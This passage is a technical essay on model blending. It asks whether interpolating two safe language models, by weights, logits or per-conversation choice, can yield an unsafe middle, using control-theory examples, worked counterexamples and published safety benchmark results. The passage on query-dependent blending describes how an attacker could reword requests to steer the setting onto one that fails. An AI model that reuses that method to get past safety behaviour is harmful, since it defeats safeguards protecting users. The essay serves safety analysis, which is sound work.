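The same temporary growth can make a controller fail either when it is blended with its mirror image or when it is rotated. Lund University's lecture *Linear Systems, 2019* (2019) considers the matrix [[−1, M], [0, −1]], which is the λ = 0 controller from the earlier example when M = 4. Rotating the matrix at one radian per unit of time leaves both eigenvalues at −1 but makes the system unstable for any M above 2. With M = 4, disturbances grow like e^(0.73t).

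Neither failure can occur with linear interpolation on a fixed linear plant if the two parents have a common Lyapunov function, a single measure of a disturbance's size that always shrinks under both.

Frozen tests can also classify a stable system as unstable. Josić and Rosenbaum describe a system, due to Wu, that has an eigenvalue of +2 at every instant, yet all its disturbances die out because the matrix rotates.

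### Shamma and Athans's resonant system

The textbook matrix has no controller in it, so one might doubt that a sensible design could fail this way. Shamma and Athans (1992), in *Gain Scheduling: Potential Hazards and Possible Remedies*, argue that the usual practice only works when the scheduling variable changes slowly. MathWorks' *Gain-Scheduled LQG Controller*, a software tutorial, reproduces their example. The plant behaves like a weight on a spring whose stiffness depends on a parameter p between −1 and 1:

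x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = −(1 + p/2)x₁ − 0.2x₂ + u

Without control, the weight oscillates for a long time. The controller adjusts to the current value of p and cancels the oscillation. The system then responds identically at every fixed p, moving to a new target in less than a second without overshooting. Anyone testing only fixed values of p would find that the controller works well at all of them.

MathWorks then varies p over time. With p = cos(0.02t), the response stays close to the fixed-setting one. With p = cos(2t), which covers the same range a hundred times faster, the system becomes unstable. Bernhardsson and Åström point out that the plant without its controller is also unstable under this faster change. The stiffness varies at about twice the spring's natural frequency, which adds energy much as a child does by pumping a swing. The controller was designed as if each value of p were permanent,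 so its design doesn't account for this added energy.

### How slowly the setting has to change

Engineers have a rule of thumb that the scheduling variable should vary slowly. In a longer account of their work, *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, Shamma and Athans turn this rule into a theorem. Suppose that, at every fixed setting, a disturbance is never larger than m·e^(−at) times its original size. Here a is a rate of decay, and m allows for temporary growth. If m = 1, there is no temporary growth and the setting can change as fast as anyone likes. If m is greater than 1, disturbances still die out as long as the closed-loop matrix changes more slowly than

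a² / (4m ln m)

The proof divides time into intervals of length (2 ln m)/a. Each interval is long enough for decay to outweigh the temporary growth, and if the matrix changes slowly enough, treating it as constant within the interval causes only a small error. The theorem limits only how fast the setting changes, so the setting can cover a wide range.

This limit can be much stricter than necessary. For Markus and Yamabe's matrix, a = 0.25 and m = √7, so the theorem guarantees stability only when the pattern turns more slowly than about 0.004 radians per unit of time. The true threshold is 0.29, about seventy times higher. Shamma and Athans acknowledge that their condition can be conservative. It rules out any chance that one period of temporary growth directly follows another, although in many systems this wouldn't happen anyway.

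The theorem assumes stability at every fixed setting and derives stability under slow change, as does the more general result in Shamma and Athans's 1991 article. It therefore also doesn't address the unstable blends described earlier, and engineers have to show separately that the fixed settings are stable.

Shamma and Athans show that two versions of a controller can respond identically at every fixed setting but differently when the setting changes, because they store their internal state in different ways. The choice of version could determine whether the loop is stable.

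Leith and Leithead report that engineers often cite slow-variation results to justify a design but rarely calculate how slow the variation must be for their own system. The quantities needed for this calculation are often hard to determine. The danger also arises in practical applications such as magnetic bearings, which hold a spinning rotor in place without touching it. Wu and Kim write that earlier gain-scheduled controllers for these bearings could become unstable when the rotor's speed changed rapidly.

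### What carries over to AI models

These examples show that safe behaviour at the tested settings doesn't by itself imply safe behaviour between them, even with two variables, exact equations and simple averaging.

These examples can't be used to estimate how often failure occurs, because their inventors chose the numbers to produce it. Stoustrup and Komareji say that simple gain interpolation usually works well, and Leith and Leithead describe gain scheduling as widely and successfully used. That record is only mildly reassuring for AI, because engineers check the intermediate settings and revise designs that perform badly, and because success rates for aircraft controllers are weak evidence about language models.

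Stability is also a different kind of property from refusing a request. It concerns what happens as a system's output keeps returning as input, which can turn a small difference between settings into a very large one. In the two-variable example, the larger eigenvalue is −0.05 at λ = 0.06 and +0.085 at λ = 0.08. After 100 units of time, a typical disturbance has shrunk to less than 1% of its size in the first case and grown about 5,000-fold in the second. A model's response also involves some feedback, since each token depends on the earlier ones, but it soon ends, which leaves less time for a small difference to grow.

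An AI agent working through a long task is closer to the control case. It edits files, runs commands and reads the results, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Consider a hypothetical coding agent that makes two kinds of mistake, bad edits and misread files. With the first parent, each bad edit leads to four misread files on average, but misread files cause no further mistakes. With the second, each misread file leads to four bad edits on average, but bad edits cause no further mistakes. Mistakes therefore die out with either parent. If blending averaged these tendencies, then at λ = 0.5 each bad edit would lead to two misread files on average and each misread file to two bad edits, so mistakes would multiply. The arithmetic is the same as for the two controllers, and mistakes would multiply for any λ between about 0.067 and 0.933.

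Nobody knows whether blending real agents averages their tendencies in this way, but in this example a short test could miss the problem. If a tester gave the blended agent one bad edit and counted the mistakes in its next step, there would be two, compared with four for the first parent, so the blend would look like an improvement. The tester would find the problem only by letting the agent run long enough for its mistakes to cause others.

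Control engineers can use the equations for the plant and the controller to calculate the eigenvalues at any setting, and in the two-variable example one short formula gives them for every setting. AI developers have no comparable formula for a language model's failure rate as a function of λ.

The danger from moving settings could arise if software adjusts λ automatically. Suppose a rule moves a chatbot towards its harmless end whenever the conversation looks risky. The chatbot's answers then affect the setting, which affects its next answers, creating a second feedback loop. Leith and Leithead note that a schedule driven by the system's own output is harder to analyse than one driven from outside. Shamma and Athans (1988), in *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems*, study such schedules for conventional controllers and again rely on slow variation.

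It is unclear what "slow" would mean for a chatbot. In a stable control loop, the effects of an old setting fade at a known rate, so engineers can compare how fast they change the setting with that rate. In a chatbot, text written at an old setting stays in the conversation, so changing λ gradually may offer less protection than it does in a control loop.

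## Mathematics of blending: when two safe endpoints guarantee a safe middle

Two stable controllers can blend into an unstable one, so a developer who has tested only the parent models needs some other reason to trust the blends. The shape of the failure-rate curve r(λ) could provide one. If the curve has no peak between its ends, no blend fails more often than the worse parent. The curve's shape depends on whether the developer blends whole conversations, probabilities or weights.

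### The condition

Mathematicians call r quasi-convex if, for any three settings a < b < c,

r(b) ≤ max(r(a), r(c))

Taking a = 0 and c = 1 gives r(λ) ≤ max(r(0), r(1)) for every blend. So if both parents fail on at most 1% of prompts, every blend does too. A quasi-convex curve can fall, rise, or fall and then rise, but it can't rise and then fall. It can also jump, for example from a failure rate of 0.1% to 0.9% at λ = 0.63.

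Quasi-convexity guarantees only that no blend fails more often than the worse of its two endpoint models. If the helpful end of a dial fails on 30% of prompts, the failure rate could be as high as 30% at every setting short of the harmless end.

Tests can refute quasi-convexity by finding a setting that clearly fails more often than tested settings on both sides of it, but they can't establish it. A developer who wants to rely on quasi-convexity has to derive it from how the blend works.

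An average of quasi-convex failure rates may not be quasi-convex, so deriving quasi-convexity for each prompt separately isn't enough. Suppose a model fails on prompt A only when λ is at least 0.4, and on prompt B only when λ is below 0.6. Each prompt's failure rate changes just once, so each is quasi-convex. But the average over the two prompts is 50% at both ends and 100% between 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging does preserve convexity, a stricter condition that requires a curve never to rise above the straight line between any two of its points.

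### One parent at random for each conversation

The safest blend leaves both models as they are. At the start of each conversation, the system picks the second parent with probability λ and the first with probability 1 − λ, and uses that parent throughout. Then

r(λ) = (1 − λ)r(0) + λr(1)

This is a straight line, so it is convex and the endpoints bound it. If the parents fail in 0.2% and 0.8% of conversations, the failure rate at λ = 0.7 is 0.62%. The argument doesn't depend on how the models work, and it applies to any definition of failure as long as the judge looks at one conversation at a time.

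The drawback is that no conversation gets intermediate behaviour, which is usually what a customer wants from a dial. A user who opens many conversations will also get responses from both parent models, and might get half of a dangerous recipe from each even if neither would have supplied both halves.

The guarantee disappears if the system picks a parent afresh for each token. Suppose one parent always opens with "Sure" but then offers a harmless alternative. The other always opens with a refusal, but would give dangerous instructions if it had to continue a text beginning with "Sure". Neither parent gives dangerous instructions by itself. If the system draws a parent separately for the opening and the continuation, it gives them with probability λ(1 − λ), which is 25% at the midpoint. Each token's probability is still linear in λ, but the probability of a whole response is the product of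 its tokens' probabilities, which can peak in the middle. Averaging the parents' next-token probabilities has the same effect as drawing a parent for each token.

### Averaging log-probabilities

Methods that mix logits average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine models trained for different objectives in this way. With two models, each possible next token gets the score

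π₀(token)^(1 − λ) · π₁(token)^λ

and their method picks the token with the highest score. Other methods divide the scores by their sum and draw a token at random from the resulting probabilities.

A blended model can have a higher harmful rate than either parent even in a single choice among three outcomes. Suppose one parent refuses 98.9% of the time, gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and deflects (changes the subject) 0.1% of the time. The other has the same harmful rate, but its refusal and deflection rates are swapped. At the midpoint, refusing and deflecting each score √(0.989 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0314, and the harmful answer scores √(0.010 × 0.010) = 0.010. Dividing the harmful score by the sum of all three scores, 0.0729, gives a harmful rate of about 13.7%.

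| Setting | Refuse | Harmful | Deflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| λ = 0.1 | 97.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| λ = 0.25 | 91.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| λ = 0.5 | 43.1% | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| λ = 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |

This happens because the parents are safe in different ways. Averaging logarithms heavily penalizes any outcome that has a very low probability under either parent, and here that includes both safe outcomes.

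The scores cannot add up to more than 1, so dividing by their sum never lowers them. So if both parents give an outcome the same probability, the blend gives it at least that probability. But real harmful answers can be worded in many ways, and if the parents give those wordings different probabilities, the total harmful rate can fall.

A developer can bound the increase by checking that both parents give the same safe outcome a probability of at least s. If neither parent has a harmful rate above ε, the blend's harmful rate is then at most ε/(ε + s) at every setting. With s = 0.5 and ε = 1%, this is about 2%. Two refusals in different words would not count as the same outcome.

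Shi and colleagues' rule of always picking the highest score would never choose the harmful answer in the table. But if the parents' probabilities, in the same order, were (0.59, 0.40, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.40, 0.59), the rule would choose a safe answer from each parent and the harmful answer from the blend for any λ between about 0.10 and 0.90.

Liu and colleagues show that, for idealized training, averaging the log-probabilities of whole responses gives the best possible policy for a weighted sum of rewards. Their result is compatible with these failures. In the last example, if the model both parents were trained from gave the three outcomes equal probability, the harmful answer would have the highest average reward, because deflecting scores very low on one reward and refusing scores very low on the other.

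This doesn't mean that mixing logits usually makes models more harmful. The best combination of three instruction-following models that Shi's group found reduced toxicity on the ToxiGen test to nearly zero. But they searched for that combination, so we can infer little from it about other combinations.

### Averaging weights

With weight interpolation, two parents can behave identically on every possible input and still have a blend that fails. Take a network with two hidden units:

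output = v₁ · relu(w₁x) + v₂ · relu(w₂x)

Here relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first parent uses only the first unit, with w₁ = v₁ = 1 and the other weights at 0. The second parent uses only the second unit, with w₂ = v₂ = 1. Both compute relu(x). Interpolating gives w₁ = v₁ = 1 − λ and w₂ = v₂ = λ, so the blend computes

((1 − λ)² + λ²) · relu(x)

At the midpoint, the blend outputs half of what either parent does. Suppose the network is a detector that raises an alarm when its output reaches 0.8, and that it should raise one at x = 1. Both parents output 1 there, so their failure rate on this input is 0%. The blend's output falls below 0.8 whenever λ(1 − λ) exceeds 0.1, so its failure rate is 100% for λ between about 0.113 and 0.887. Testing the parents' behaviour alone, however thoroughly, therefore cannot give a general bound on the blend's failure rate.

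The problem is worse in deeper networks. If the network had ten layers of weights instead of two, and the parents used separate units in every hidden layer, the midpoint would output only 0.2% of the original signal, and the detector would start to fail at about λ = 0.022.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have more ways of storing the same function in different weights. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list several, including one that involves the query and key matrices, whose product determines how strongly each token influences another. Reversing the sign of every number in both matrices leaves their product unchanged. But if two parents differ only by this reversal, blending them multiplies the product by (1 − 2λ)². At the midpoint the product is zero, so that part of the network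 no longer gives relevant tokens more weight than irrelevant ones.

Li and Shen also measured the loss barrier between real models, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two parents minus the parents' average loss. A language model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that come next. For two independently trained Pythia models with a billion parameters each, the barrier was 4.60, meaning that the worst blend typically gave the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability that the parents did. Li and Shen then rearranged the weights of both models so that corresponding parts lined up, without changing what either model computes. This reduced the barrier to 0.23. The method worked less well for OLMo-7B, whose barrier remained much higher.

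*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) has a larger set of equivalent parents, 50 transformers that all reach about 99% accuracy on the same number-theory task. The researchers blended each of the 1,225 pairs at 21 settings without first aligning the weights. Each pair's accuracy at its worst setting ranged from 11% to 82%.

### Linear mode connectivity

Most developers who blend language models start from models that share pre-training, which blend much better than models pre-trained separately. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the loss barrier between them is close to zero. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this usually occurs when the networks share their early training or their weights have been aligned. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that making networks much wider can also be enough.

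In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of image models from the same pre-trained weights and generally found no drop in performance when they interpolated between the two. Rame and colleagues found a similar result for models fine-tuned on different rewards, even after twice as much training, and concluded that a shared pre-trained start is the main condition for it.

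That condition isn't always sufficient. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied copies of BERT, an early language model, whose fine-tuning differed only in the random seed, which set the data order and the last layer's starting weights. Some pairs had large barriers between them. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, some copies had learned to rely mostly on shared words, a shortcut that led them to treat "the dog was scared by the cat" as following from "the dog scared the cat". Others had learned to use the grammar. Copies with the same strategy blended well, while copies with different strategies had barriers between them even on ordinary sentences.

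*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports a similar pattern for image classifiers. Fine-tuning with a large learning rate, which changes the weights in bigger steps, created a barrier between the fine-tuned model and the pre-trained model it started from, and the two relied on different features of the image. This may matter for safety because the two models being blended can pass the same refusal tests for different reasons. For example, one might recognize dangerous requests while the other reacts to certain words.

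Even a barrier of zero wouldn't establish quasi-convexity, because the barrier compares blends only with the two endpoints. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) interpolated between image classifiers with aligned weights. In the widest networks in its main experiment, accuracy was on average 0.18 percentage points above the nearer parent's at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, but it dropped towards the midpoint. The error rate therefore rose and then fell between 0.1 and 0.9. The effect is tiny, but tests at only 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 would have suggested that blending only improves accuracy.

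Juneja's group propose a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. They also warn that good connections between every pair of parents don't guarantee a good blend of three or more, because a triangle of settings can have low loss along all three edges and still have a high-loss region in its interior.

Connectivity also describes an average over examples. Loss barriers differ between individual examples, and *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) ranks training examples by them.

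Similar weights alone do not guarantee that a blend of two safe models is safe. Rame's group prove that, when the parents' weights are close together, the blended model's predictions approximately equal the weighted average of the parents' predictions, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between the weights. If "predictions" means logits, however, this average is the log-probability blend from the table, which can be far more harmful than either parent. A guarantee would require the parents to be so close that their probabilities, and not just their logits, change almost linearly between them.

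Individual answers can contain errors even when average quality doesn't drop. Rame's group print summaries of one news story at eleven values of λ. The story is about mobs in Malawi killing people they suspected of being vampires. In the summaries from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.8, the mobs arrest suspected vampires. This is probably a mistake, since the authorities make the arrests in the λ = 0.9 summary. Neither parent's summary says that mobs made arrests.

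### A published bound and its assumptions

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, state a bound that resembles the one a safety claim needs. Their system, DAMI, blends an Instruct model, which answers directly (λ = 0), with a Thinking model, which first writes out long reasoning (λ = 1). A proposition that they call "interpolation validity" holds that, for every λ from 0 to 1,

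L(θ(λ)) ≤ max(L(θ₀), L(θ₁)) + ε

where L is the loss on a task and ε is a small tolerance. This is the endpoint bound with some slack, applied to loss instead of failures.

Yang's group argue that both models come from the same pre-trained model, that fine-tuning keeps each in that model's basin, or region of low loss, and that the straight line between two points in the basin therefore stays inside it. The last step assumes that the basin is approximately convex, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A horseshoe-shaped basin is connected, but the line between its tips leaves it. For the fine-tuning step, they cite a theorem by Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, who supported it with experiments on images. Juneja's BERT models also come from one pre-trained model and still have large barriers between them, so a shared origin can't imply the bound in general. The proposition gives no value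 for ε, and any pair of models satisfies it if ε is large enough.

As further evidence, Yang and colleagues report that the two models' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, so they point in almost the same direction. At a similarity of 0.99, two weight vectors of equal length still differ by about 14% of that length. Models this similar can still behave very differently. The Thinking model writes out its reasoning in every answer, while the Instruct model never does.

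Measurements support the bound better than the proof does. For a pair of 4-billion-parameter models, average accuracy on five sets of maths problems was 78.4% at λ = 0, 81.0% at 0.3, 85.3% at 0.5, 89.9% at 0.7 and 88.2% at 1. The error rate falls and then rises slightly, so it is quasi-convex at these settings. On the easiest set, accuracy at 0.3 was 94.0%, just below the parents' 94.3% and 95.5%, but this could easily be noise.

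Over the same five settings, the share of answers with written-out reasoning was 0%, 0%, 64%, 100% and 100%. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly even when accuracy changes fairly smoothly. The change also came at different settings for different problems. At λ = 0.5, the blend wrote out its reasoning in 83% of its answers to the easiest problems but in only 50% of those to one set of hard competition problems. If failures to refuse started and stopped at different settings for different prompts, the overall failure rate could peak, as in the example with prompts A and B.

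A model can satisfy the bound on average loss and still fail seriously on a few critical prompts. Suppose L is an average over 10,000 prompts, of which ten are critical, and ε is 0.01. The loss on each of the ten could rise by 10 without breaking the bound. This would cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 22,000, from 99.9% to less than 0.01%. Even with ε = 0, lower loss on the other prompts could offset the same failures.

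A different loss would make the bound useful. If p is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer to a critical prompt, then the probability of failure, 1 − p, is at most −ln p. A developer could define L as the average of −ln p over critical prompts only. The failure rate on those prompts would then be at most L, so a proof that L stays below 0.01 at every setting would also prove that the failure rate stays below 1%. Yang's group don't attempt this, and all their tests measure capability on maths, images and video.

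### A different setting for every query

DAMI sets λ automatically for each query and builds the blended model before answering, which takes about five seconds, or under one second if both parents are already in memory.

In one version, the researchers train a small model to score candidate settings. For each training problem, they compare pairs of settings and prefer the more accurate one, or the one with shorter answers if the two are about equally accurate. The trained model then picks the setting for a new query.

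The other version needs no training. It asks both parents for an immediate final answer and calculates how confident each is, from 0 to 1, based on the probabilities of its most likely tokens. If these confidences are c₀ and c₁, then

S = 1 − (c₀ + c₁)/2 + |c₀ − c₁|

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − 0.3)/0.3))

Low confidence or disagreement raises S and moves the blend towards the Thinking model. For example, λ is 0.30 when both parents have a confidence of 0.95, and 0.79 when one has 0.9 and the other 0.5. On the 4-billion-parameter pair, this version reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the Thinking model, and generated 40% less text than that model.

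Since S lies between 0 and 1.5, the formula gives only settings between about 0.27 and 0.98. The system never runs either parent unblended, so safety tests of the two parents would not cover any setting it uses.

Testing r(λ) at fixed settings can also mislead here, because the query determines the setting. If each of 100 settings fails on exactly one of 100 prompts, and each fails on a different one, the failure rate is 1% at every setting. But if the rule that chooses settings matched each prompt with the setting that fails on it, the system would fail every time. A real rule is unlikely to produce so many bad matches by chance, but an attacker can search for them by rewording a request until λ moves to a setting that fails on it. To guard against this, a developer would need a bound that holds for each prompt at every setting the rule can choose.

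### Why blends can be optimal for quadratic rewards

Rame and colleagues have a separate argument for blending weights, which concerns the quality of the trade-off between rewards. They assume that each reward is quadratic in the weights and peaks at the parent trained on it:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

The number ηᵢ is the reward's curvature, or how quickly it drops as the weights move away from the peak. If a user gives reward i the weight μᵢ, setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero shows that the best possible weights are

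θ = Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ μᵢηᵢ

For every preference between the two rewards, the optimal model is a weighted average of the parents. The best blending weight λ usually differs from the preference weight. If the two rewards are weighted equally but the second curves four times as sharply as the first, the best λ is 0.8, not 0.5.

The argument needs the quadratic formula to hold throughout the region between the parents, each reward to have the same curvature in every direction, and training to find each peak exactly. Rame's group relax the assumption about curvature for two rewards. Each weight in the network then has its own ideal λ, but the blend has to use one λ for all of them. The loss from this compromise depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. If each parent falls short of the other's reward by the same amount Δ, then with equal preferences the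 best blend is at most

Δ(M − 1)² / (4(M + 1)²)

below the true optimum. This is about 3% of Δ when M = 2 and 17% when M = 10. Rame and colleagues expect blends to do worse when the rewards strongly conflict, because the parents' weights are then likely to be further apart and the curvatures more different.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the gap with two rewards and a model that has only two weights, x and y:

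R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

R₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The parents are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their midpoint is (2, 0). When the two rewards count equally, the optimum is (2, −0.6). The average reward is −3.5 at the midpoint, −2.86 at the best blend and −2.6 at the optimum. Xie and colleagues get closer to the optimum by training each parent on a mixture of both rewards before blending. For language models, Shi and colleagues prove that, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy for a weighted combination of rewards may not be any blend of the parents' weights.

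Under its assumptions, the quadratic argument implies that the reward between the parents never falls below the lower of the two endpoint values, because a quadratic reward with a peak follows a downward-curving parabola along the line between them. The detector's output is also a parabola in λ, but it curves upwards and dips in the middle, which Rame's assumptions rule out. The bound also covers only the average reward, not the failure rate.

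The argument also doesn't include a safety limit, because a weighted sum lets a gain on one reward offset a loss on another. Suppose R₁ in Xie's example is a safety score that must not fall below −3. The plain average of the parents scores −2 and passes. The true optimum scores −3.56 and fails, even though it has the higher weighted sum.

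## Experiments that blend the weights of two models

No general theorem covers the weight blends that developers make, so any reason to trust them has to come from experiments. Most of these experiments measure capability, but a few measure safety at several settings between the parent models. Their results range from steady change to sudden drops.

### From a base model to its instruction-tuned version

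Instruction tuning, the training that turns a pre-trained base model into an assistant, tends to make models overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu and colleagues found that the average confidence of Gemma-3 models rose from about 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy. They blended tuned models with their base models to reduce this overconfidence. Many of the blends were better calibrated than the tuned model, and some were also more accurate than both the tuned and base models.

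Because the base models lack full safety training, Hu's group also ran two safety tests, ToxiGen and WMDP, with the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. They count a higher ToxiGen score as safer. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a lower score is safer.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
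|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

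Gemma's ToxiGen score barely changes through λ = 0.5, reaches 58.1 at 0.8, and then jumps by 28 points between 0.9 and 1. A straight line between the parents' scores would put the blend at 0.9 at 82. Qwen's score doesn't rise until the last step, which adds almost 25 points.

The WMDP scores peak between the two parents. Every Gemma blend scores higher than both of its parents, and so does every Qwen blend from λ = 0.4 upwards. If a developer had set a maximum WMDP score of 61%, both Qwen parents would have passed, but six of the nine Qwen blends would have failed.

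These peaks may come from a general gain in accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen's accuracy also peaks at λ = 0.7, at 45.8% compared with 43.6% and 43.1% for the parents. A blend that answers ordinary questions better than either parent will probably answer hazardous ones better too, so the extra accuracy that makes it attractive may also push it over a limit on hazardous knowledge.

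All nine Gemma blends and six of the Qwen blends score worse on WMDP than their base models, which is further evidence against Hu's claim that any blend is at least as safe as its base model. Hu and his co-authors regard the WMDP scores as stable, but they urge developers to run rigorous safety tests on any blend they choose.

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

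√(p(1 − p)/n)

Hu's group report no error bars, but the ToxiGen scores in *BYOL* are all whole multiples of 1/940, so the test probably has 940 questions and a standard error of about 1.6 points. Qwen's lowest-scoring blend is 2.5 points below its base model. The difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so this dip could easily be noise.

WMDP has 3,668 questions, which makes its scores about twice as precise as ToxiGen's. Qwen's peak is 1.7 points above the base model (about 1.5 standard errors), and Gemma's is 2.4 points above the higher-scoring parent (about two standard errors). The uncertainty is probably smaller than these standard errors suggest, because the parents and blends all answer the same questions. MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions, shows the same kind of peak for both pairs. The WMDP peaks are therefore more likely to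 be real than the ToxiGen dip, though they are small.

### What the ToxiGen score measures

Hu and colleagues' ToxiGen score is more likely to measure how accurately each model recognized hate speech than how often it wrote something toxic, although they describe ToxiGen as a test of "generative toxicity". ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some not. People also use it to study what models write, but its creators call it a dataset for "hate speech detection" in their paper's title.

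The scores also suggest that the test measures recognition of toxic text rather than writing. If it measured writing, about 57% of the Gemma base model's output would be toxic, whereas even GPT-2 Large produced toxic text only 4.8% of the time in the tests by Ilharco's group. Gemma's score also stays at 43.2 or 43.3 for six settings in a row, which would be strange for a toxicity rate but normal if the model gave the same answer to every question. Two 4-billion-parameter language specialists in *BYOL* have similar scores, 42.5 and 43.3.

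If always giving one answer scores 43.2, always giving the other scores 56.8. Nearly all the blends score close to one of these two numbers. Gemma's blends score 43.2 up to λ = 0.5 and just above 56.8 at 0.8 and 0.9, while all of Qwen's score slightly above 56.8. Gemma's apparent improvement between 0.5 and 0.8 may only be a switch from giving mostly one answer to giving mostly the other. Counting the "yes" and "no" answers at each setting would show whether it is.

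The jump between 0.9 and 1 also needs an explanation, because *BYOL* got a very different result with the same tuned parent. Its developers blended the tuned Gemma-3-12B with a model they had trained on Chichewa. The tuned model scored 86.2 in their test, within two questions of Hu's result for it, and the Chichewa model scored 60.6. Their blend still scored 86.5 with only 40% of the weight on the tuned model, while Hu's scored 58.2 with 90%.

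One possible reason is that the Chichewa model had also been instruction-tuned, unlike Hu's base model. Another is that Hu's group ran the tuned model differently from the blends, for example with the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Other scores jump at the same step. Llama-3.1-8B rises from 39.2% to 73.0% on a test of instruction following, and Qwen2.5-7B from 35.8% to 49.0% on hard maths problems. But Gemma-3-12B's instruction following hardly changes, at 76.2% and 77.1%, so the cause of the jumps doesn't affect every test. Researchers could check whether the drop comes from the weights by running the tuned model through the blending software at exactly λ = 1, and then testing 0.95 and 0.99.

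### Nine scores on two curves

The test of instruction following is IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Hu's group gave it to blends made in several ways. Spherical interpolation, for example, follows an arc between the parents' weights instead of a straight line. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose parents score 29.4% and 71.3%, the results were:

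| λ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 31.1 | 23.1 | 43.3 | 27.0 | 50.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 56.9 |
| Spherical | 31.6 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 |

A developer who tested the linear blends only at 0, 0.5 and 1 would get 29.4%, 50.1% and 71.3%, which fall almost exactly on a straight line. That line predicts about 54% at λ = 0.6, but the measured score is 32.7%. Testing at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 would also show a smooth rise and miss the low scores in between.

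Sampling noise can't explain the low scores, because the standard error is about 2 points and the linear and spherical blends at λ = 0.7 are 22 points apart. Yet these two blends are nearly the same model, and their accuracy differs by at most 0.34 points on the other four tests that Hu's group ran.

The erratic-looking linear scores fall on two fairly smooth curves. At 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, they are within 3 points of the spherical scores. At each of the other five settings, they are between 60% and 65% of the spherical score. A fault in the evaluation at those five settings would produce this pattern, and seems much more likely than a model that gets worse and recovers three times.

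Results for a smaller model also suggest a fault. At λ = 0.5, the linear and spherical blends of Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same accuracy and calibration error on three multiple-choice tests, so their weights are probably almost the same. Choudhary and colleagues explain that this can happen because MergeKit, which both groups used, switches from spherical to linear blending when the parents' weights point in nearly the same direction. But the two Qwen blends score differently on IFEval, at 24.8% and 20.0%.

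The published scores don't show what went wrong. One possible cause is a wrong stop marker in some of the blends' configuration files, which would make a model keep writing after finishing its answer. Extra text can break a word limit on IFEval, but it has no effect on a multiple-choice test that only compares the probabilities of the options.

A fault like this still matters for safety because users receive the configuration files along with the weights. If the files for λ = 0.6 are wrong, the product at 0.6 malfunctions even if its weights are sound. If the fault is only in the developer's test setup, the measured failure rate at 0.6 could be far too high or too low.

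### Adding a skill to a safe model

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured r(λ) more directly in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They built 120 merged models, one for each combination of three safety-trained starting models, two added skills, four merging methods and five settings from λ = 0.2 to 1. One skill was mathematics, and the other came from an "uncensored" model, altered so that it no longer refused requests. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as a failure only if two automatic judges both called it unsafe.

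With the uncensored model, the failure rate rose at every step, from 20% to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17% to 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four merging methods agreed to within 3.5 points. This is some of the best evidence for predictable change, because no blend at the tested settings was worse than the unsafe end of the range. However, the steps were 0.2 wide, and the curves average the four methods.

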